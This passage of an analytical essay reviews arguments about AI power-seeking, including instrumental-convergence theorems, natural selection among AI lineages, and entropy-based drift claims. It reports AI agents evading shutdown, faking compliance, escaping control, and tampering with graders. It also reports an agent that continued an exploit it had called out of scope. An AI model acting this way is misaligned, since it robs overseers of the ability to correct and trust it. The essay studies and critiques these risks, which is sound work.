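
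The result isn't a tautology, because seeking power can mean taking a slower route to the same reward. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one route leads to three final states, and a quicker route leads to only two of them. The slower route gives more power. But if the states' rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the quicker route is better two-thirds of the time, namely whenever one of its two states is the best of the three.

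Thorstad tests the theorem by replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. Suppose the robot's Dreamland consists of a thousand ways of counting sheep. Then 1,000 out of every 1,003 arrangements put the highest value in Dreamland, so "most" reward functions favor going there and leaving people alone. If that is a good prediction, developers have an easy way to make AI safe. It is more plausibly a bad one, presumably because any sensible agent would see little difference between counting sheep and being off. In that case, the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, and the same objection applies to the original theorem. A modeler can change the share of arrangements that favor shutdown just by dividing the same situation into more or fewer states.

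### Why a trained system isn't a random draw

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements may be more likely than others, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They also note that their theorems cover optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments, and that trained policies are rarely optimal. Thorstad illustrates the problem with a person who could help an old woman across the street or rob her, and who values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, and if blackmail and murder are added as options, the vast majority of arrangements produce a criminal. But this doesn't make the person more likely to commit a crime, because upbringing and learning didn't assign the values at random.

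Krakovna and Kramar try to close this gap by considering only goals that fit the training. Suppose developers train the robot in one house and then put it in a new building with an off switch and *n* rooms. Krakovna and Kramar assume the robot can't get back to any situation from its training. The training data then place no limits on the rewards the robot's learned goal assigns in the new building. If a goal makes the robot switch off there, swapping the value of being off with that of any of the *n* rooms gives a goal that fits the training equally well but makes the robot stay on. At least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that fit therefore lead it to avoid shutdown, provided rewards are never negative and the robot cares enough about the future.

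To turn this fraction into a prediction, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks uniformly at random among the goals that fit. They call this a simplifying assumption, but most of their argument depends on it. In their model, being off in the new building is a brand-new state, so a robot that has switched off on request a thousand times in the old house is no more likely to do so in the new building. The same assumption led to the wrong prediction that a network would label new strings no better than chance. It would be realistic only if training taught the robot nothing about shutdown in general.

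Thorstad argues that wrong goals become less likely as systems train on a wider range of situations, and that the known examples of goal misgeneralization mostly involve very simple agents. Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because an answer to a hypothetical question doesn't reliably predict what an agent does with a real task. In the hacking incident that Großmann recounts, an agent wrote that an exploit was outside the intended scope but continued with it anyway. Still, GPT-4o's answer counts against the idea that a capable system would misread such an instruction as permission to do anything.

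### If the goals were random after all

Gallow grants the most pessimistic assumption, that a superintelligent agent's desires are a random draw from all possible desires. Under this assumption, an agent making a one-off choice between two options is equally likely to prefer either, even if one would bring it far more resources, because it may care about anything, including how it gets what it wants. For example, an agent that wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would only lose time by acquiring resources first.

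Random desires do make the agent somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The agent also tends to keep its desires. Suppose it can choose between two outcomes if it keeps them, but will certainly get a third if it changes them. If each outcome is equally likely to be its favorite, it has a 2/3 chance of doing best by keeping its desires. It also favors acts that lead to more choices later, much as in Turner and colleagues' theorem, but those acts may not be the ones that keep it alive. Suppose the agent can end a game safely or play a round of Russian roulette, and faces the same choice again whenever it survives. Gallow finds that, other things being equal, it is more likely to play, because playing leads to more possible choices.

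Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome. This is a good objection to calling catastrophe the default, but an agent with random desires would still be alarming. Gallow also proves that such an agent, given three options, has at least a 25% chance of choosing each one. If one of the options were to disempower humanity, nobody should accept those odds. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, similarly says that even a 50% chance of a power-seeking superintelligence would be more than enough to worry about. The case for reassurance therefore depends on training producing goals that are much better than random.

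Tarsney defends a limited version of instrumental convergence. Suppose an agent maximizes expected utility, and nothing we know makes it more likely to value one outcome than another. If one option lets the agent bring about everything a second option does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose the first. But most real choices close off some possibilities and open up others, so it may be impossible to say which option gives more power. For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any single outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it make any single outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the first option, which gives it a 100% chance of success instead of 92%. An agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers the second, which gives it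 a 25% chance instead of 11%.

This difficulty largely disappears if an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any goal would make such power attractive, unless the agent already expects to do very well without it or seeking it has very serious downsides. Such an agent would seek power by default, but not necessarily, since its goals could include an aversion to power. Tarsney expects the thesis to predict much less in a world like today's, where even the most powerful can't hope for near-absolute power and trying to get it is usually risky.

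## Natural selection among AI systems

An AI system can gain influence without having any goal of gaining it. If some systems happen to behave in ways that lead people to run more copies of them, those systems will become more common whatever their goals are. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, concludes from this that the most influential AI systems of the future will probably be selfish. Yudkowsky and Soares use human evolution as an analogy for training, but Hendrycks claims that natural selection will literally act on AI systems. The argument runs roughly as follows:

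1. AI systems differ from one another, new ones resemble old ones, and some spread more than others.
2. Natural selection acts on any population with these features.
3. Competition among companies and among armed forces will weaken safety measures until selection matters more than what designers intend.
4. Natural selection usually favors selfish behavior, and the conditions under which it favors altruism won't hold between AI systems and people.
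5. So the most influential AI systems will be selfish.

"Selfish" here describes a system that behaves in ways that help it spread, often at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. Suppose one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, and another tells its agents not to get caught. The second company's agents have more options, so they will sometimes earn more, and rivals will copy them. Similarly, an AI system built into a company's daily operations is harder to shut down than one with a simple off switch, so it is more likely to be running years later.

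In lecture slides with the same title, Hendrycks (2024) writes that some misalignment "is inevitable given natural selection", which is a much weaker claim than saying disaster is inevitable. The original paper doesn't treat selfish AI as inevitable, since it proposes countermeasures and says that unprecedented global coordination could stop the competition that drives selection.

### What selection requires

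The biologist Richard Lewontin formulated the conditions in the first premise. Individuals must vary, later individuals must tend to resemble earlier ones, and different variants must spread at different rates. An individual's rate of spread is its fitness. AI systems meet these conditions easily. Developers adapt models to different customers, base new versions on old ones, and retire the versions that few people use.

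An equation by George Price describes how the average of any trait *z* changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(*f*/f̄, *z*) + E_s[*z*′ − *z*]

Here *f* is a system's fitness, f̄ is the average fitness, and *z*′ is the average trait of the system's successors. The first term, a covariance, is the effect of selection. It is positive if systems with more of the trait have more successors. The second term, the effect of transmission, is the average difference in the trait between successors and their predecessors, weighted by each predecessor's number of successors.

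Suppose half of all agents are scrupulous and half are not, and that each unscrupulous agent has 11 successors for every 9 a scrupulous agent has. Selection alone lowers the scrupulous share from 50% to 45%. If developers also retrain the new agents, and this makes one in ten of the unscrupulous agents' successors scrupulous, retraining adds 5.5 percentage points and brings the share to 50.5%. If both effects repeat every generation, the share settles at 55%.

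Hendrycks correctly cites Price's equation to show that Darwinian reasoning applies outside biology. But the equation holds for every population, including one that is becoming kinder, so we can't use it to predict whether AI systems will become selfish. That depends on which traits spread and how much developers change in each new version.

### Why altruism might not extend to people

Natural selection sometimes produces altruism. For example, vampire bats regurgitate blood for group members that have failed to feed. Hendrycks considers several mechanisms that could explain such behavior and argues that none of them protects people from AI.

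Animals may help others that can return the favor, but a far more capable AI system would gain little from people's help, just as people rarely cooperate with ravens. Under Hamilton's rule, selection also favors helping relatives if the benefit to the recipient, multiplied by how closely the two are related, exceeds the helper's loss. But people are more closely related to cows than to any AI system. Groups of cooperators can outcompete other groups, but a group of AI systems might do better without human members. A more intelligent system might reason its way to morality, but Hendrycks replies that this would protect people only if there are moral truths that reason can discover, if following them is good for people, and if the system acts on them.

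These are good reasons not to rely on AI systems becoming altruistic on their own. But a system can also serve people because people choose which systems to copy. This doesn't require kinship, and it works as long as people keep making that choice.

*Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objected that Hendrycks had made his case in words even though evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models. Two 2026 papers provide such models, and in both the outcome depends on conditions that people can influence.

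### A tree of designs

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their own successors. Genetic mutations are mostly small, random and roughly reversible, but an AI system could design a successor very unlike itself. Harris therefore represents possible programs as an endlessly branching tree. Each program has some probability of proposing each design that branches from it, and nothing returns to an earlier point on the tree. People don't control the proposals, but they control fitness by deciding how much computing power each program's descendants get.

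Selection does not necessarily make such systems fitter over time. In biology, it does so in the special case where offspring are exactly like their parents. The transmission term in Price's equation is then zero, so average fitness rises by its variance divided by its mean, which is never negative. This is a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem. But when every generation brings a major redesign, transmission can matter more than selection. For example, if each program proposes only one successor, and each successor is less fit than the last, there are no alternatives to select among and fitness can fall to zero.

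Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value if that value is finite and the population satisfies a condition called η-locking. Every program must have at least a fixed probability η of producing a "locked" copy, which has its parent's fitness and produces only copies of itself. Suppose η is 0.1 and the highest reachable fitness is 2. Since at least a tenth of the unlocked programs' offspring are locked, the unlocked population can multiply by at most 1.8 per generation. A locked line with a fitness of 1.9 will eventually outnumber the unlocked population, and locked lines with a fitness closer to 2 will eventually outnumber that line.

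A developer who always keeps the old version running beside the new one does something similar. But the theorem also requires a locked program's fitness to stay constant forever, and customers may lose interest in an old model. The theorem gives no estimate of how long the process takes.

High fitness is good for people only if fitter programs are also more useful. Suppose evaluators give a program up to 10 units of computing power for being useful, and a deceptive program can trick them into giving as many as 2 more. Only a program that is as useful and as deceptive as possible can reach the maximum fitness of 12. Harris proves that, under η-locking, a population with this kind of fitness approaches maximum usefulness and maximum deceptiveness, even if no program intends to deceive anyone.

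The proof assumes that usefulness and deception evolve independently, that their effects on fitness add up, and that deception increases fitness. If evaluators caught enough deceptive programs and cut off their computing power, honest programs would be the fittest. The theorem therefore shows a risk of rewarding systems for impressing people, but it doesn't prove that deception must spread. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined computational tasks instead of by human judgment. This could still lead to reward hacking, but it would remove the advantage of deceiving human evaluators.

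### Alignment as insurance

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask when selection would favor AI systems that benefit people. In their model, copies of an AI system that share a policy form a lineage. In each training and deployment cycle, a copy either uses a fraction *c* of its resources to provide a service to people, which counts as aligned behavior, or uses all of them to replicate.

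People have to direct some benefit specifically at the AI lineages that help them, or those lineages would lose out to the others. If their help only made people richer and better able to support AI, all lineages would share that benefit, but only the helpful ones would use resources to provide it.

Repairs are one way to do this. Copies in a lineage may share weights, data centers and power supplies, so a single failure can hit all of them. Suppose such a failure happens in a given cycle with probability *p*, and people then restore only the copies that had behaved well. Aligned behavior then puts a lineage at a slight disadvantage in normal cycles but saves it when a failure occurs.

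Let *f* now stand for the share of a lineage's copies that behave in an aligned way. If the lineage can't restore itself, it shrinks in a shock to a size proportional to *f*. In a normal cycle its growth is proportional to 1 − *cf*. Because growth compounds, the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth, so selection maximizes

*p* ln *f* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *cf*).

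The maximum is at *f* = *p*/*c*, or at 1 if *p* is greater than *c*. If the shock probability *p* is 0.02 and the growth penalty for alignment *c* is 0.05, selection favors an aligned share *f* of 0.40. A lineage with no aligned copies grows faster until the first shock, which wipes it out.

People also make mistakes. Let *s* be their targeting accuracy, meaning that they restore an aligned copy with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. Let *k* be the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of people's ability to restore it. If *s* is greater than ½, the favored share becomes

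*f*\* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)*k*/(2*s* − 1),

or zero if this is negative and 1 if it is greater than 1. The second term is there because self-directed copies sometimes get help without having paid for it. The third is there because a lineage that can repair itself needs less insurance. With the same shock probability and cost as before:

| Targeting accuracy | Self-restoration, relative to human capacity | Favored aligned share |
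|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 or more | 0 |
| 0.77 or less | any | 0 |

A lineage can therefore stop benefiting from alignment long before it can do without people. This could happen if it invests in its own backups, because selection favors replacing alignment with backups entirely once they provide more protection for the same resources. It could also happen if the number of AI systems grows faster than people's capacity for repairs, because each copy then gets less help.

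The formula also assumes that copies in a lineage choose independently, which lets the lineage hedge. That may be unrealistic for copies running the same weights. If all the copies acted alike in each cycle, a lineage would do best by always making the same choice. At a targeting accuracy of 0.9 and with no self-restoration, a lineage that is always self-directed would then outgrow one that is always aligned, so the favored share of aligned choices would fall from 0.28 to zero.

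These shares are low partly because people in the example help only after a failure. In normal cycles they can also reward good behavior with money, data or hardware. Let the reward be a fraction *B* of a copy's normal resources. Selection favors full alignment if

(2*s* − 1)*B* ≥ *c*.

At a targeting accuracy of 0.9 and a cost of 0.05, a reward of 6.25% is enough. Lo and Zhao point out that this condition resembles Hamilton's rule, with people's ability to tell good behavior from bad replacing relatedness. If so, people can give AI systems a reason to serve them without being their kin. This weakens Hendrycks's fourth premise as long as people control enough of the resources AI systems need.

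### Whether the favored share is enough for people

Even if selection favors some alignment, it may not be enough for people to survive. In the model, aligned activity makes the human population grow and self-directed activity makes it shrink. If both effects are equally strong, and AI's influence keeps growing without limit, at least half of AI activity must be aligned for people to survive. If self-directed activity does only a quarter as much harm as aligned activity does good, a fifth is enough.

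In the model, the human population declines to zero if the share is too low and AI systems can outgrow the human population without human help. This doesn't happen if the AI systems depend entirely on people for repairs, because as the human population shrinks, the systems recover less well from shocks, their numbers fall, and the pressure on people eases.

The result can also depend on luck. In one set of simulations, a larger human population was better at repairs, which made alignment more valuable to AI systems. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 random sequences of shocks from the same starting point. Within ten human generations, the share of AI systems that were aligned rose above the level people needed in 52% of the runs. More early shocks could help people, because they slowed the growth of AI while the human population was still expanding.

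The simulations illustrate how the mechanism works, and Lo and Zhao caution that the thresholds aren't forecasts. Nobody knows the real values of *p*, *c* or *s*, and the results depend on how long a cycle lasts. The model also leaves out the institutions through which people act. For example, if everyone benefits from checking which AI systems deserve help but only some people do the work, the model predicts that those people will have fewer descendants and the habit will die out. A government can avoid this by paying inspectors out of taxes.

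Lo and Zhao cite recent work, including a 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, on whether people and AI could form a new evolutionary relationship or even undergo a major transition. In such a transition, organisms that once reproduced independently come to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole, as an animal's cells do. Such a partnership would give AI systems a lasting stake in people's survival. But in Lo and Zhao's model, selection can break up the partnership if AI systems become able to reproduce on their own.

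### Imperfect control

People can also influence which systems spread before a failure occurs, by restricting those they judge to be self-directed. Lo and Zhao model this restriction as a penalty that reduces how fast such systems multiply. In their model, some systems comply, while others avoid the penalty by spending resources to appear aligned or to replicate outside human control.

Suppose that complying reduces a system's growth by 10%, faking compliance by 15%, and escaping by 20%, and that evaluators misjudge 10% of the systems that don't fake or escape. Compliance then spreads fastest only if the penalty for being judged noncompliant is between about 12% and 56%. If the penalty is weaker, openly noncompliant systems grow faster. If it is stronger, compliant systems lose so much growth when evaluators misjudge them that systems that fake compliance grow faster.

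Strict control doesn't have to backfire. If evaluators misjudged only 5% of systems, compliance would beat faking and escape under any penalty, even a complete ban. But if faking were easier than compliance, no penalty would make compliance the best strategy. Evaluators can therefore help most by making faking harder and by not punishing honest systems by mistake.

Replacing human judges with software, as Harris suggests, may not be enough to achieve this. Lo and Zhao report that in the OpenAI evaluation that led to the intrusion at Hugging Face, much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

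Alignment that depends on control can also fade once control ends. If people then help all systems indiscriminately, fully aligned systems with a 5% disadvantage lose ground to self-directed ones in every normal cycle. After 50 cycles, which Lo and Zhao treat as one human generation, the ratio of aligned to self-directed systems has fallen to about 8% of its starting value. If people keep directing their help at aligned systems, the change can be much slower. In three simulated cases, the average aligned share was still at least 0.87 one human generation after control ended, although it was falling toward values between 0.20 and 0.48.

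### Domestication

Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, since they vary, they resemble their parents, and some have more puppies than others. Yet centuries of selection have made many breeds meek and obedient, because people kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from breeding. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), Boudry and Friederich use this comparison to argue that Hendrycks relies on two meanings of "natural selection". The conditions that AI systems clearly meet cover every kind of selection, including deliberate breeding, but the tendency toward selfishness comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces.

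To tell the two kinds of selection apart, they ask whether people control reproduction, the criterion biologists commonly apply to animals. By this standard, today's AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which models to develop, release and withdraw. A language model doesn't produce its successor by competing in the wild against slightly different copies of itself. Developers also borrow ideas from one another and redesign systems from scratch, which makes AI development even less like natural evolution.

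Boudry and Friederich think domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become a grave danger if they copied themselves and competed for resources without human supervision. They call this "going feral". In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry describes Darwinian selection as a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, whatever they are made of. By contrast, he thinks instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

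The comparison with dogs shows that AI won't necessarily become selfish just because selection acts on it. It is less reassuring about deception, because breeders can select only on traits they can observe, such as aggression in a dog that bites, and an AI system might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich argue that an AI system would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They also see no compelling reason to expect selfishness to build up over many generations without designers noticing and selecting against it.

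But deception can begin without a selfish motive. If people prefer a chatbot that flatters them slightly, developers will copy it, and the next version may flatter them a little more. Harris's theorem describes this kind of gradual process, where deception spreads because evaluators reward it. The theorem doesn't show that the process would go unnoticed, so developers could still stop it if they could measure deception well.

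Boudry and Friederich also expect that if superintelligent AI systems take over their own design, they will plan their evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. A single system that controlled all the others could do this, but people's safety would then depend on its goals. If several such systems competed, selection would still act on them, because the lineages whose plans led to more copies would become more common.

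### Who decides which systems multiply

Hendrycks and his critics both expect danger if selfish AI systems can spread freely, and both accept that people could prevent this by controlling which systems spread. They disagree mainly about the third premise, which concerns whether that control will survive competition among developers.

Hendrycks argues that competition to build the most impressive systems has already led developers to give up transparency, and that it will lead them to give up more control. He notes that Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers later turned to neural networks, which perform better but are much harder to understand.

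Boudry and Friederich answer by pointing to technologies that became safer under competition. Airlines depend on passengers' trust. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although some early critics had predicted that competition would erode its safety standards. Consumer preferences, liability laws and regulation can all make unsafe products less successful.

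These examples show that competition doesn't have to reduce safety. But a plane crash is hard to hide and kills the airline's own customers, whereas a company whose AI agent quietly breaks the law may profit while somebody else suffers the harm, and neither may find out exactly what the agent did. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than nuclear power, because it has many more uses and ways to fail, and its designers understand it less well. They reply that breeders succeeded without understanding genetics, although breeders did produce some poisonous potatoes.

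A developer can control its own models and still have little freedom in what it selects for. Suppose safety work makes one developer's business grow 5% less than a rival's with each new generation of models. After 50 generations, the ratio of its size to its rival's will have fallen to about 8% of its starting value. This assumes that the gap in growth never closes, but it would close if customers paid a little more for the safer models or if the law required the same work from both companies. To prove the outcome inevitable, Hendrycks would need to show that no such measure can last, and the history of aviation suggests that some can.

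People could also lose control without any AI system escaping. A company might let AI systems design its next model, test it and decide whether to release it, while a manager approves decisions that nobody has time to check. By Boudry and Friederich's criterion, such systems would be domesticated only in name. People might be able to regain control while AI systems still need them for chips, electricity and repairs. If AI systems no longer needed people for any of these, a single loss of control could be permanent.

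## Entropy, drift and the accumulation of small failures

Alignment might also wear away without competition among systems. Some researchers expect an AI system's values to decay without maintenance, much as roofs and machines do. In *The Second Law of Intelligence*, Fadli (2025) proposes a law modeled on the second law of thermodynamics, under which the entropy of an isolated system (roughly, its disorder) never decreases.

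Fadli lists *n* goals that a system might be pursuing and gives each a probability *p* based on the system's behavior. The system's "ethical entropy" is

S = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

added up over all the goals. It is 0 if the system certainly pursues a single goal, and it reaches its maximum, ln *n*, if every goal is equally likely. The unit is the nat. A system that has a 90% chance of pursuing one goal and a 10% chance of pursuing another has an entropy of about 0.33 nats. Under the proposed law, entropy changes at the rate

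dS/dt = σ − γ.

Here σ is the rate at which random noise in training and flawed rewards produce entropy, and γ is the rate of "alignment work", such as further training on human feedback. Because σ is never negative, entropy can't fall without such work.

Fadli argues that far more settings of a network's weights produce misaligned behavior than aligned behavior. Each training step uses only a small random sample of the data, so the weights change partly at random, and Fadli expects them to drift into the larger, misaligned region as a gas spreads to fill a room. Fadli calls this "a statistical inevitability" but later concedes that provably aligned systems might be exceptions.

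The main problem is that ethical entropy measures how mixed a system's goals are, not how bad they are. The CoinRun agent that always ran to the end of the level had an ethical entropy near zero, even though its goal was wrong. Fadli acknowledges that zero entropy means alignment only if the single goal is the intended one, but the law does not use this condition.

The law is also false as stated. If all the goals are equally likely, entropy is already at its maximum, so any change in their probabilities lowers it. The comparison with a gas fails because nothing pushes gas molecules back to where they started, whereas training keeps pushing the weights toward a lower error. Noise makes the weights jiggle around a point of low error, like a marble in a shaken bowl, and they stop changing when training ends. Whether that point is a good one depends on the training objective.

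Fadli simulated a model with seven billion parameters, and its entropy rose from 0.32 to 1.69 nats without alignment work and fell to zero with enough of it. But the simulation only solved the equation above numerically, so it couldn't have contradicted the law. Even if the theory is right, there is fairly good reason for hope, because the alignment work it requires grows with the logarithm of the number of parameters. A model ten times larger would need only about 10% more.

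### Measuring ethical entropy

A follow-up, *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models* (Fadli, December 2025), applied the idea to Llama 3 70B, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5. Fadli used five kinds of response in place of goals: helpful and aligned, helpful but misaligned, a proper refusal, an improper refusal, and an irrelevant answer. Each model answered each of 100 prompts 100 times. Half the prompts tested truthfulness and half asked for something harmful. A small language model, trained on 1,500 hand-labeled responses, sorted the answers.

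Fadli compared each tuned model with a less aligned relative. The developers of Claude and Gemini haven't released untuned versions, so Fadli used other models from the same families. Entropy averaged 0.70 nats in the less aligned models and 0.12 in the tuned ones. Fadli reports that over 1,000 simulated interactions, entropy rose by about 0.013 nats per step in the less aligned models and hardly at all in the tuned ones. From this difference, Fadli estimates that the alignment work keeping a tuned model stable is at least 0.012 nats per step.

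These numbers are inconsistent. With five kinds of response, entropy can't exceed ln 5, or about 1.61 nats. At 0.013 nats per step, it would reach that maximum after about 124 steps, and 1,000 steps would add 13 nats. Fadli assumed a constant rate for the less aligned models. In a separate test of a chatbot, entropy rose by 0.36 nats over 500 interactions, about 18 times slower.

The results are also evidence against the law. The tuned models' entropy stayed flat over the 1,000 interactions without any further training, which suggests that alignment work can last for a while after people stop doing it. And the measure still doesn't distinguish good behavior from bad. A model that always complies with a harmful request scores 0 on that request, while a model that gives a safe, helpful answer half the time and properly refuses the other half scores 0.69, about the same as the less aligned models.

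### What physics requires

Fadli writes that the analogy with thermodynamics "is not merely metaphorical", because both kinds of entropy count the hidden arrangements that fit what an observer sees. The two share a formula, but it applies to any set of probabilities, including the frequencies of letters in a novel. The second law is a further claim about matter and energy, and it holds only for isolated systems. A data center isn't isolated, since it takes in electricity and gives off heat. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) explains that living things stay orderly in the same way, by exchanging energy and matter with their surroundings.

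Physics does set a minimum price for restoring order in a computer's memory. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit must release at least

*k*T ln 2

of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of 16 bits each, and somebody overwrites them all with a saved copy. The minimum is then about 5 × 10⁻⁸ joules, which a one-watt bulb uses in 50 nanoseconds. Real computers use vastly more, but restoring a file from a backup is still cheap.

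*Control Entropy* uses Landauer's principle to argue that people's loss of control over AI is a physical process. It claims that recovering lost knowledge of what a system is doing takes more thermodynamic work than human minds can supply in time. The figures don't support this. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, which is enough to meet Landauer's minimum for erasing more than 10²¹ bits every second. People do lose track of automated systems, but this happens because they become inattentive or lose their skills.

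Copying errors don't have to accumulate either. Suppose each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping before the next check. If an engineer keeps three copies and uses the majority value, the chance of an error falls to about three in a trillion, and with five copies to about one in 10¹⁷. Better error-correcting codes achieve this with much less storage. The calculation assumes that copies fail independently, so it doesn't cover a bug that corrupts all of them at once.

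A perfectly preserved system can still start to behave badly when its users or tasks change, and a perfect copy of a misaligned system is just as misaligned. When people improve a system, they also have to check whether the new version is as well aligned as the old one. That can take a lot of work, but the second law of thermodynamics has no bearing on how much.

### Drift under correction

Liu (2026) uses the language of entropy more cautiously in *Intelligence Entropy Principle and the ADE Stability Engineering Framework*, and proposes as an engineering principle, not a physical law, that disorder in groups of AI agents grows exponentially if nobody intervenes. In Liu's equation, disorder shrinks whenever outside rules suppress it faster than it grows. Liu reports about 100,000 trials in which agents without such rules silently lost between 69% and 98% of the information they passed to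 one another. A protocol for verifying delivery cut the losses to about zero.

Steady correction can also limit drift without ever eliminating it. If each update adds one unit of drift and removes a tenth of the drift already there, the total settles at ten units however many updates follow. In *A Mathematical Theory of Value*, Qian (2026) derives a similar result for a population of agents with different goals. Their average goal settles at a distance from its target inversely proportional to the strength of correction, so doubling the correction halves the remaining misalignment. Qian couldn't confirm the formula on advanced language models, because their goals didn't differ enough to test it.

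But somebody has to know what to correct toward. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, argue that a society of AI agents can't keep evolving, stay isolated from people and remain safe all at once. Let π be the pattern of outputs that people consider safe, and let Θₜ be the state of all the agents after round *t*. If the agents train only on their own output, each state depends only on the one before, and a standard theorem gives

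I(π; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π; Θₜ).

The mutual information I measures how much the agents' state reveals about what people consider safe. Wang and colleagues conclude that this information "inevitably decays", but the theorem establishes only that it can't increase. Agents that keep an unaltered file of their original safety rules and examples never lose the information in it, and they can read the file without breaking their isolation.

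Wang and colleagues also describe a more specific way to lose safe behavior. Suppose the agents train on 10,000 new samples each round, and a certain safe response has a one-in-10,000 chance of appearing in each sample. In about 37% of rounds, it won't appear at all. The researchers assume that a response missing from one round becomes even less likely to appear in later rounds. This assumption is plausible, but developers can prevent the loss by mixing saved examples of the response into every round.

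In their experiments, small groups of agents built on the model Qwen3-8B trained themselves for 20 rounds. In the group that used reinforcement learning, the average harmfulness of responses to attacks rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale, and truthfulness fell. A group that learned by storing memories became harmful more slowly but lost truthfulness faster. So drift does happen when nobody guards against it. Wang and colleagues suggest outside checks on the training data and regularly comparing the agents with a saved version, which developers can restore if the agents drift too far.

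The explanation of drift in terms of energy is less convincing. On this account, agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, joined in with an invented religion called Crustafarianism because correcting a false claim takes more energy than accepting it. But a network like Qwen3-8B does about the same amount of arithmetic for each token whether it agrees or disagrees. The agents may instead have been continuing a joke.

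### Physics on the side of AI

Merlo and Barandiaran, in *Beyond fatalism*, observe that discussions of the ecological crisis often take on a fatalistic tone when they invoke thermodynamics. Effective accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, find encouragement in the same physics. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, set out their case in 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*:

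1. The physicist Jeremy England's theory of dissipative adaptation explains how matter driven by an outside source of energy can organize itself to absorb and use up more of that energy.
2. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy, meaning energy that can do useful work, and turns it into entropy.
3. Intelligence helps living things and civilizations capture energy.
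4. So physics favors ever larger and smarter civilizations, whether biological or not, and attempts to control their development from above will fail.

If this were right, keeping AI within human limits would mean working against a law of nature. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* accepts England's mathematics but rejects the second step. England starts from the known result that a process producing an amount of entropy ΔS (in units of Boltzmann's constant) is e^ΔS times as likely as its exact reverse. He then compares the chances of reaching two different end states, which depend on four factors: how much energy the system dissipates on the way, how close each end state is to thermal equilibrium, how easily the process could reverse, and how much dissipation varies from one path to another. More dissipation makes an end state more likely only if the other three factors are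 equal.

Intelligence may not increase dissipation. Sunlight that falls on bare soil turns into heat just as it does after passing through a tree. Mercury has no life, yet it receives and gives off roughly as much solar energy as Earth. The theory of dissipative adaptation also requires an outside source of energy, so it doesn't apply to the universe as a whole. And if the aim were to produce entropy, throwing matter into a black hole would work better than feeding it to bacteria, and better still than giving it to a civilization. In the LessWrong discussion of *the predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a commenter quotes a 2015 warning from Jeremy England, who proposed the theory, that the idea "should seem like too simple an idea to be true".

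Fadli and Verdon start from similar physics, but Fadli expects AI to decay without constant effort, while Verdon expects it to flourish if people leave it alone. Neither expectation follows from the second law of thermodynamics. Even if physics did favor systems that use more energy, that would be no reason to expect such systems to be good for people.

### How small risks add up

One part of the argument from decay needs no physics. If a system can fail in any year, its chance of failing at some point grows with time. Let *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on be its hazard rates in successive years. The probability that it fails within *T* years is

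1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)…(1 − *h*_T).

The result depends heavily on how the hazard rate changes:

| Yearly hazard rate | Failure within 100 years | Failure ever |
|---|---|---|
| Steady 1% | 63% | Certain |
| 1%, halving every decade | 18% | 18% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 5% | Certain |
| 0.1%, doubling every decade | Over 99.9% | Certain |

When every yearly failure rate is below 100%, eventual failure is certain if and only if the rates add up to infinity. This can happen even if the rate has no lower bound above zero, as in the third row, although the chance of failure there takes about 10³⁰ years to reach 50%.

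### The perpetual safety machine

Yampolskiy argues that the hazard from superintelligence can't fall far enough. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he accepts that people may do a good job with the next few models, but says that controlling systems which keep learning and changing would take a "perpetual safety machine". Fridman reports that Yampolskiy puts the probability of AI killing everyone at 99.99% or higher. A constant hazard rate would have to be about 9% a year for the cumulative probability to reach 99.99% within a century.

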